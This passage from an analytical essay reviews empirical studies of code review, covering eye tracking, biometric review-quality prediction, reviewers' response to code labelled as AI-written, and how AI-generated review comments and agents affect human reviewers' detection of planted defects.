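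To exclude passing glances, the researchers counted only fixations, moments when the gaze rests in one place. The gaze had to stay within a circle 30 pixels wide for more than 50 milliseconds, or two or three consecutive measurements. The circle was wider than the height of a line of text, about 22 pixels, so the system could credit a look to the line above or below. Other researchers use stricter limits. For example, a 2026 study of code labelled as AI-written required 200 milliseconds. A line can therefore count as read in one study and unread in another, and anyone building a tool that marks lines as read automatically must also choose an arbitrary threshold.

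Five graduate students each reviewed six C programs that were 12 to 23 lines long and had no comments. The students knew that each program contained one planted logical defect, and they had up to five minutes per program. The researchers discarded three of the 30 reviews because too much of the gaze data was unusable.

The students typically read the whole program briefly from top to bottom, then concentrated on particular parts. They looked at 72.8% of the lines in the first 30% of the review time. The researchers called this first pass the scan, and measured it as the time each student took to read 80% of the non-blank lines. Students whose scan took less than 0.8 times the average took up to 2.5 times the average time to find the defect. Those who scanned more slowly found it faster than average.

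This is surprising because the time to find a defect normally includes the scan, so a slow scan should delay the discovery. The researchers suggest that a careful scan helps the reviewer pick out suspicious lines, while a reviewer who scans too quickly gets stuck on irrelevant ones.

But the evidence is thin. The 27 reviews came from only five people, so one or two of them could have produced much of the pattern, and the paper gives no correlation coefficient. Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues claim the difference only on average in *Exploiting Eye Movements for Evaluating Reviewer's Performance*, a journal article on the same 30 reviews. Sharif, Falcone and Maletic (2012) returned to the question in *An eye-tracking study on the role of scan time*. Theirs is one of several studies in which reviewers began with a scan, but the habit could be common without being helpful.

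The finding also gives little support for marking lines as viewed. The scan ended, by definition, when a reviewer had read 80% of the program, so a tool that marks viewed lines would have shown 80% for both fast and slow scanners. The groups differed in how long they took to reach 80%, and one went on to find the defect much sooner.

For 51.8% of the variables in the study, reviewers looked back at the declaration soon after first seeing the variable in use. Rereading is a normal part of review, so a tool that hides or fades code after one look may get in the way. However, the researchers found no significant link between this habit and how well people reviewed.

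The other observation came from interviews. When the researchers showed the students only the code and asked what they had been thinking, most answered in general terms, for example that they had started with the main function. When the researchers replayed the students' eye movements, the answers became specific. One student reported not having checked the condition of a loop. This suggests that a record of reading can help people remember what they skipped, which is the purpose of viewed marks. However, the students had already finished their reviews, so it is unknown whether they would have used the record to find anything.

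### iReview and badly reviewed regions

A record could also include an estimate of whether someone read the code well. Researchers at the University of Coimbra in Portugal built iReview, which shows reviewers which parts of the code they should look at again. In the setup described in Cruz's master's thesis, *iReview* (2022), an eye tracker made for video games, costing about 260 euros, sits below the screen, and a wristband measures the reviewer's pulse and the electrical activity of the skin. The program divides the code into regions, such as a loop or a series of calculations, and uses the time of each measurement to match the pulse to the region the reviewer was looking at.

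*iReview* (Madeira, 2022), a set of slides, describes a program of the same name that labels regions of code as well or badly reviewed. The program estimates the reviewer's cognitive load from small variations in the time between heartbeats, which change with mental effort. A statistical model then combines this estimate with the region's complexity, the time spent reading it, the number of times the reviewer returned to it, and the reviewer's experience. Madeira shows results for two such models. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and K-nearest neighbours gives a region the same label as the most similar regions in its training data.

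Training requires code regions whose correct labels are known. Cruz summarises an early experiment from 2021 in which participants reviewed programs with planted bugs they hadn't been told about. In Madeira's slides, a region counts as well reviewed if the reviewer found all its bugs, and as badly reviewed otherwise.

Hijazi, Duraes and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Evaluation of Modern Code Reviews Through Intelligent Biometric Program Comprehension*, report that the approach predicted review quality with an accuracy of 87.77%, plus or minus 4.65 points. The correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.85. They also checked their estimates of cognitive load against EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The University of Coimbra's *BASE Mental Effort Monitoring Dataset* lists 64 EEG channels, which is too much equipment to wear at work, so the researchers wanted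 to replace it with a wristband.

How good an accuracy of 88% is depends on how common each label is. If reviewers had missed a bug in 80% of the regions, a program that labeled every region badly reviewed would be right 80% of the time without any sensors. If the study included regions without bugs, those regions count as well reviewed even if nobody read them carefully. Since complexity is one of the inputs, the model may also have partly learned which code is difficult, and would then give similar warnings to every reviewer.

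The overall accuracy also doesn't show how much each input contributes. An extension such as LineageLens could record reading time and return visits without a wristband. If those two inputs account for most of the accuracy, a simple log of them could warn reviewers almost as well as the full set of inputs.

Even if a tool correctly predicts that a reviewer has missed a bug, warning the reviewer may not help them find it, because someone who didn't recognise the bug on the first reading may not recognise it on the second either. To show that the warnings help, the researchers would have to give them to some reviewers, withhold them from others, and compare how many bugs each group finds.

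### Code that reviewers believe an AI wrote

Reviewers may read differently when they think a machine wrote the code. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* with 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, for up to ten minutes per file, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers labelled some passages as the output of an invented AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. People had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without, so only the label differed.

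Participants looked longer at the labelled code, mainly where it was complicated. For a six-line passage with nested conditions, the label added about five seconds to a typical 15 seconds. For a 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. Reading the label can't explain much of this, because the same kind of label made a negligible difference on short, simple passages.

The researchers also measured saccades, the jumps the eye makes between fixations. Long saccades suggest skimming, and short ones suggest reading line by line. The label made no difference to saccade length. Many participants said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the researchers conclude that they only spent more time on it. This conclusion assumes that saccade length measures thoroughness. Someone who rests longer on each line may well be thinking harder about it, which eye tracking doesn't measure.

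The researchers planted faults in all four files, but they told participants that they wouldn't assess their performance, and did not evaluate whether anyone found the faults. Participants did write review comments, so a rough count may still be possible. Khojah and colleagues cite an older study in which the time reviewers spent looking at buggy code correlated with the number of bugs they found. Longer reading could uncover more bugs, but people also keep looking at a line once they suspect it.

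In the study, a visible label on a piece of code changed how long people looked at it, even though 20 of the 32 participants said it hadn't changed their approach. A "viewed" label might also change how people read without their noticing, and might well have the opposite effect, drawing them away from code that deserves a second look.

The participants in this study reviewed short files under a time limit, and none of the code was AI-generated. AI-generated code may have patterns that slow reviewers down or reassure them. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) describes a study that combines eye tracking with brain, heart and skin measurements and a performance score. It concerns people who program with an AI and check its output as they go, so it is less relevant to colleagues who see only the finished change.

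### Review coverage and defects after release

Researchers have also used the records of whole projects to look for a link between review and defects. In 2014, McIntosh and colleagues studied whether measures such as review coverage, the share of merged changes that received any review, can explain how many defects appear after a release. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), Krutauz, Mockus and colleagues reexamined that study's data and added data from the Chrome browser.

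In both datasets, the apparent influence of review changed greatly depending on which other variables were in the model. Models that left out review fitted the data equally well or better. The strongest predictors of later defects were earlier defects, the size of the module, and who had written it.

The researchers then used Bayesian networks, which can separate direct influences from indirect ones, and found no direct effect of the review measures on later defects. Changes without any discussion tended to be in files that had already had many defects, and those files went on to have more.

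An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a project has 100 changes to fragile files, 60 of which got no discussion, and 100 changes to stable files, 20 of which got none. Whether or not anyone discussed them, 20% of the changes to fragile files and 5% of those to stable files cause a defect.

| | Changes | Later defects | Share with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without discussion | 80 | 13 | 16% |
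| With discussion | 120 | 12 | 10% |

Changes without discussion look much more dangerous, even though discussion is assumed to have no effect. Comparing defects in files that reviewers marked as viewed with defects in files they didn't can mislead in the same way, because reviewers might mark easy files and leave hard ones for later.

*Does Order Matter?* cites research in which 75% of the defects reviewers found made the code harder to change later but didn't affect its behavior at the time. Fixing these defects has value, but few of them would appear in a count of defects after release, so the Krutauz study doesn't show that review is useless.

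Review coverage also shouldn't be used as a measure of the share of lines viewed, because it counts whole changes. If a project merges nine reviewed changes of ten lines each and one unreviewed change of 1,000 lines, its review coverage is 90%, but reviewers have read at most about 8% of the lines (90 ÷ 1,090). Even a firm link between coverage and later defects wouldn't show whether a progress bar helps a reviewer who has already opened a change.

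### An experiment on viewed marks

An experiment could answer this question with existing methods. Programmers would review a change in a realistic tool, and a random half of them would have viewed marks and a progress bar. Like Fregnan and colleagues, the researchers should keep the planted defects and the purpose of the experiment secret, because people who know that the marks are being tested may use them more diligently than they would at work.

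The researchers could place the same ten defects in changes of three sizes, for example 200, 1,000 and 3,000 lines, by adding different amounts of harmless code around them. Differences in detection rate would then reflect the size of the change, not differences between defects. Several of the defects should involve two distant files. To make the results relevant to coding agents, the researchers could use defects that people later found in agent-written changes.

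Reviewers should spread the longer changes over two or more days, because marks are supposed to help people return to an unfinished review. All the earlier experiments with planted defects used much shorter tasks. Even in *Human Attention During Localization* (2025), programmers looking for memory bugs in large C programs worked for at most two hours each. On the second day, the change's author could add a commit that breaks a file the reviewer has already read, to test whether old marks discourage people from looking again. The researchers should report that defect separately from the other ten.

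The tool should silently log which lines were on the screen, and for how long, in both groups, so that the researchers can calculate the two parts of the detection rate separately. If reviewers with marks displayed more of the code but found no more defects, either they read less attentively or the extra code had no defects.

In the jEdit experiment, each additional 15 minutes of review was associated with about one more defect found. If reviewers with marks found one more defect but also took 15 minutes longer, a reminder to slow down might work equally well. The researchers should therefore report the detection rate, the hours spent and the number of false alarms for each group.

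Such an experiment needs many people because reviewers differ so much. Uwano and colleagues cite a comparison of two reading methods in which individuals using the same method differed far more than the methods did. If detection rates vary between reviewers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a standard formula gives roughly 15.7 × (20 ÷ difference)² people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, in percentage points, at the usual 5% threshold.

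| True difference in detection rate | Reviewers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 15 points | 28 |
| 10 points | 63 |
| 5 points | 251 |

The earlier planted-defect experiments analysed between 28 and 106 people each, so a study of that size could miss a modest benefit. Testing all three change sizes with 63 people per group would require 378 reviewers, who would spend more than 1,300 hours reading at 400 lines an hour. This may be one reason why nobody seems to have run such a study.

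Researchers could use fewer participants by having each person review one change with marks and a different one without, varying the order between people. Khojah and colleagues used a similar arrangement for their labels. The risk is that someone who has just used marks may start keeping a list by hand when the marks disappear.

A company such as GitHub could run a cheaper version by hiding the "Viewed" box from randomly chosen teams for several months. Random selection would remove the problem that Krutauz and colleagues describe, since fragile files would be about equally common in both groups. But the company would have to measure the effect by later bug fixes, which depend on much besides review. It would need a very large number of pull requests to detect a small effect, and GitHub is one of the few companies that have that many.

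## Machine-written review comments as an aid to human reviewers

I found no tests of how viewed marks affect reviewers, but researchers have tested another aid, a list of comments that an AI system writes before a person starts to review. Such lists are already common, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, AI review overtook human review within months. A comment points reviewers to a line, while a viewed mark records what they have already looked at, so results for comments don't carry over directly to marks. They do show how an aid can change the way people review.

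### Reviewing with and without a supplied list

For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano and colleagues asked 29 developers, with an average of 11.4 years of programming experience, to review whole programs rather than diffs. The programs were 75 to 528 lines long and included a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe.

The researchers wrote or adapted six programs in both Java and Python and planted 48 issues in the 12 versions. Most of these issues made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it. The others, 22% in Java and 36% in Python, were functional faults, such as a number converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers instead of base 16.

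Participants reviewed one program without help, one with a review by GPT-4 (the model behind ChatGPT Plus at the time), and one with a review that listed every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote this last review themselves and asked ChatGPT to rephrase it, but told participants that it was automatically generated. Reviewers could keep, edit or delete the supplied comments and add their own. Not everyone finished all three reviews, so the researchers selected 24 reviews per condition, covering the same programs in each.

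| Result | No supplied review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied, average | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept, average | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Total time, average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
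| Reviewers' confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's review led to longer final reviews, but they contained no more of the planted issues. Two developers who hadn't taken part rated the severity of the issues from 1 (optional correction) to 3 (fault that should block approval). The average was 2.2 for the planted issues, 1.8 for other issues that unaided reviewers found, and 1.6 for other issues that GPT-4 found. The two raters agreed only modestly, so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 means little.

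Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI's comments helped reviewers find more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. They use "high-severity" to mean the planted issues, most of which concerned maintainability, so the experiment provides less evidence about serious bugs than the conclusion suggests.

The study is also too small to show that GPT-4's review made no difference. The researchers' statistical model estimates almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the standard error is large enough that GPT-4's help could have halved or doubled those odds. If unaided reviewers find an issue 50% of the time, reviewers with GPT-4's help could find it anywhere from about 33% to 66% of the time. The researchers warn that 24 reviews per condition may be too few.

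The supplied reviews didn't save time either. Reviewers who had them took longer on average, though the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as faulty. Even reviewers with the complete list had to read each comment and check it against the code. They were also about as confident as the unaided reviewers, who typically missed half of the planted issues, so confidence is evidently a poor guide to how much a reviewer has missed.

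### How a list of comments steers the reviewer

The 24 unaided reviews commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for the reviews that began with GPT-4's comments and 407 for those that began with the complete list. Individual reviewers covered about the same number of lines in every condition, so those who started from a list overlapped more with one another. In the Java number converter, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, compared with three such issues for three reviewers who had GPT-4's comments.

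Some of this overlap is inevitable, because reviewers who keep the same supplied comments will comment on the same lines, however widely they search afterwards. The planted issues are better evidence of steering. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of them on average. The table shows what share of the planted issues the final review would contain if reviewers kept all of these and then searched for the remaining 58% with different degrees of care.

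| What the reviewer does | Planted issues in the final review |
|---|---|
| Keeps the list and searches as well as an unaided reviewer, who finds half | 71% (42 + 29) |
| Keeps the list and searches half as well | 56.5% (42 + 14.5) |
| Keeps the list and stops | 42% |

The actual figure was 50%, which suggests that reviewers found little beyond the list. But the calculation assumes that GPT-4 and people find different issues. If GPT-4 mostly found easy issues that people would have found anyway, reviewers could have searched as hard as ever and still ended up near 50%. Tufano and colleagues attribute the result to both GPT-4's omissions and the influence of its comments, but their data can't separate the two. An eye tracker could help separate them by showing whether reviewers still read the lines without comments.

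An earlier experiment with 85 developers was more favourable to supplied comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli showed some of the developers a comment that another reviewer had supposedly left. It influenced what they found only when it was about a type of bug that reviewers don't normally consider, so a comment can work as a reminder. In the discount example, a question about what the callers do with `None` could prompt the reviewer to look beyond the function to the checkout page, which a remark about a variable's name would not do.

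The usefulness of AI comments therefore depends largely on what they are about. *From Code Review to Code Critique* reports that 31% of a sample of AI comments at Meta concerned best practices and 2% concerned security, compared with 7% and 19% of human comments. The comparison somewhat favors the human comments, because they had all led to code changes, while the AI sample included comments that code authors had ignored. Still, a reviewer who follows AI comments like these will spend a good deal of time on best practices.

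Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has submitted their own. This would preserve an independent first reading but wouldn't save any time, and they didn't test the approach.

### What newer models change

GPT-4 received the text of a program and a one-sentence request for a detailed review. Newer AI reviewers can search the rest of the project and run its tests, so they might find the crash on the checkout page, but their results are uneven. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small tests in which four AI reviewers from early 2026 each examined five short functions with one planted bug in each. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and the subject matter. In an earlier round, Claude reviewed a rate-interpolation function five times. Each time it questioned an assumption about sorting, overlooked the wrong interpolation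 method and declared the code correct. The study had no human participants, but the comment about sorting would have given a human reviewer a reason to look in the wrong place.

The complete list in Tufano and colleagues' experiment is the best available guide to how better AI reviewers would affect human review. People given that list usually included every planted issue in their final reviews, so a newer model that lists more defects would probably raise the detection rate. It may still not save time, since even the complete list didn't. Reviewers could save time by no longer checking the comments, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would notice wrong ones, because every comment on the list was correct. Steering may matter more with a better tool, since the remaining defects will be the ones it overlooked.

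Searches found no later experiment that gave reviewers comments from a 2025 or 2026 model and counted the planted defects they found, though one may exist. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still relies on a controlled study with the same findings as Tufano and colleagues' to warn against trusting AI reviews too much. Rahman and colleagues called for controlled studies of automation bias in reviewers that month. Other recent experiments address different questions. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) used code with planted bugs but varied what reviewers were told about the author. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) concerns whether developers accept a suggested correction.

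Companies have tried AI reviewers in everyday work, but mostly haven't measured whether they help people review very large changes. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes a 30-day trial at TATA 1mg in which an AI system based on GPT-4o reviewed a third of the pull requests. The trial measured review time but excluded the largest quarter of pull requests, so it can't show whether the tool helps with very long changes. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers at another company marked 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments as resolved, and most of those surveyed noticed a minor improvement in code quality. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up.

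Code authors seem harder to persuade than the reviewers in the experiment, who kept about four in five of the issues GPT-4 raised. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that authors on public GitHub projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. Adopting a suggestion means changing the program, whereas a reviewer can keep a comment with no effort.

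### A million pull requests in three eras

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects between May 2022 and February 2026. They divided each project's history into three eras. In the first, no generative AI took part in reviews. The second began with the first pull request comment from a language model. The third began with the first comment from an AI agent, which can look up other parts of the project and run tools before commenting. They then grouped the projects by how quickly each had adopted AI reviewers.

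| How projects adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Pull requests with an AI agent's review in the agent era | Days per 1,000 lines: before AI, then change by the agent era | Pull requests with a "review smell": before AI, then change by the agent era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 36% | 8.5, −2.5 | 83.8%, +2.0 points (not significant) |
| Quickly, starting with language models | 22% | 93% | 5.4, −0.1 (not significant) | 83.6%, +4.4 points |
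| Quickly, once agents arrived | 32% | 76% | 10.4, −4.5 | 81.0%, +2.5 points (not significant) |

The researchers measure speed as the number of days from opening a pull request to the final decision, divided by its size in thousands of lines. This allows comparison between changes of different sizes, but it makes reviews look faster when changes grow. At 10.4 days per 1,000 lines, a 100-line change takes about one day. If the change grew to 176 lines and took just as long, the figure would fall to 5.9, which is the whole improvement in the last row. Larger changes probably don't explain all of the improvement, since the share of pull requests over 500 lines stayed flat and fewer took more than two days. An approval without reading also counts as an extremely fast review.

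Quality is harder to judge from these data. Review smells are warning signs in the process, such as a missing description or a decision that takes more than two days, and more than 80% of pull requests already had at least one before AI was introduced. The increase came mainly from the Review Buddies smell, which occurs when one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that comments on everything meets this definition automatically. And a pull request that only an AI has reviewed doesn't count as lacking review. The smells can reveal dependence on one reviewer, but they don't count defects, so they can't show whether people miss more of them.

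In 75 to 95% of the reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agent posted a summary of the change and the human replied with a single short comment. In one example, the reviewer wrote "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the change was then merged. Zhong and colleagues see this as agents taking over the inspection and giving people a useful starting point. It could also be steering in practice, with the reviewer judging the summary and not the code. The researchers stress that their results are associations, which can't show that agents caused either the speed or the short replies.

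### Prizm: regrouping a long diff

An AI reviewer can also rearrange the change for the person reading it. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, describes how Salesforce built such a system, Prizm, for its own engineers. AI tools had increased the company's code volume by about 30%, and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Reviews were taking longer overall, but the time spent on the largest pull requests had levelled off or fallen, which the company took as a sign that reviewers were no longer engaging with them.

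Prizm analyses a pull request in the background, which can take up to five minutes for a large one. It splits the diff at file, function and module boundaries, then groups the parts by purpose. It merges groups that depend on one another, share files or have similar aims. A reviewer can then read a change to the program's internal logic together with the matching change to the user interface, even if they are far apart in the file list. Prizm also comments on possible vulnerabilities and explains its reasoning so reviewers can check it.

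Grouping related parts addresses the difficulty that reviewers in the jEdit experiment had with delocalized defects, although that experiment's test of better orders was inconclusive. In the discount example, however, the checkout page isn't part of the diff, so there is no second change to group with the function. Prizm might still flag the page because it draws on the wider codebase for context.

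Appajodu and Boyapati write that early use at Salesforce showed that this kind of review can scale. They give no figures for defects found, review time after adoption or the number of teams using it. Prizm also monitors defects and incidents in released software for patterns that reviews should have caught, so Salesforce may have the data for a comparison. Without one, readers can learn from the post why the company built Prizm, but not whether it works.

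### Directing attention and recording it

Viewed marks can directly improve only how much of the code a reviewer reads. A good AI comment can also help the reviewer recognise a defect they might have read past, by explaining it, but it may lead them to read less of the code elsewhere. Reviewers can see from the marks which files they haven't finished, but they can't tell from a lack of comments whether a file is free of defects or the AI missed one.

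In Meta's system, a component called Spotlight picks out the regions of a diff that most need a person's attention. If it finds none, and the change matches what the developer asked for, the author can declare the change correct and merge it without waiting for a colleague's review. The researchers tested Spotlight on 208 changes in which people had found a real problem. It flagged only 58% of them as needing a comment, and one of its top five findings pointed to the right place in only about 10%.

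*From Code Review to Code Critique* reports that nobody had traced a defect to a self-reviewed change since the launch. But 0.33% of these changes were reverted, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones. The difference may be due to chance, since reverts are rare and teams chose whether to join. Even so, the system is supposed to select safer changes for self-review, so one would expect fewer reverts.

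The author's declaration, like a viewed mark, is a record that doesn't prove anyone read the code. Viewed marks and AI comments could correct each other if a tool hid the AI's comments on a file until the reviewer marked the file as viewed. The reviewer would read without being steered, and the comments would then give them a reason to reopen a file they had considered finished. They could still tick the box early to see the comments, so a trial would have to check whether they had read the file first.
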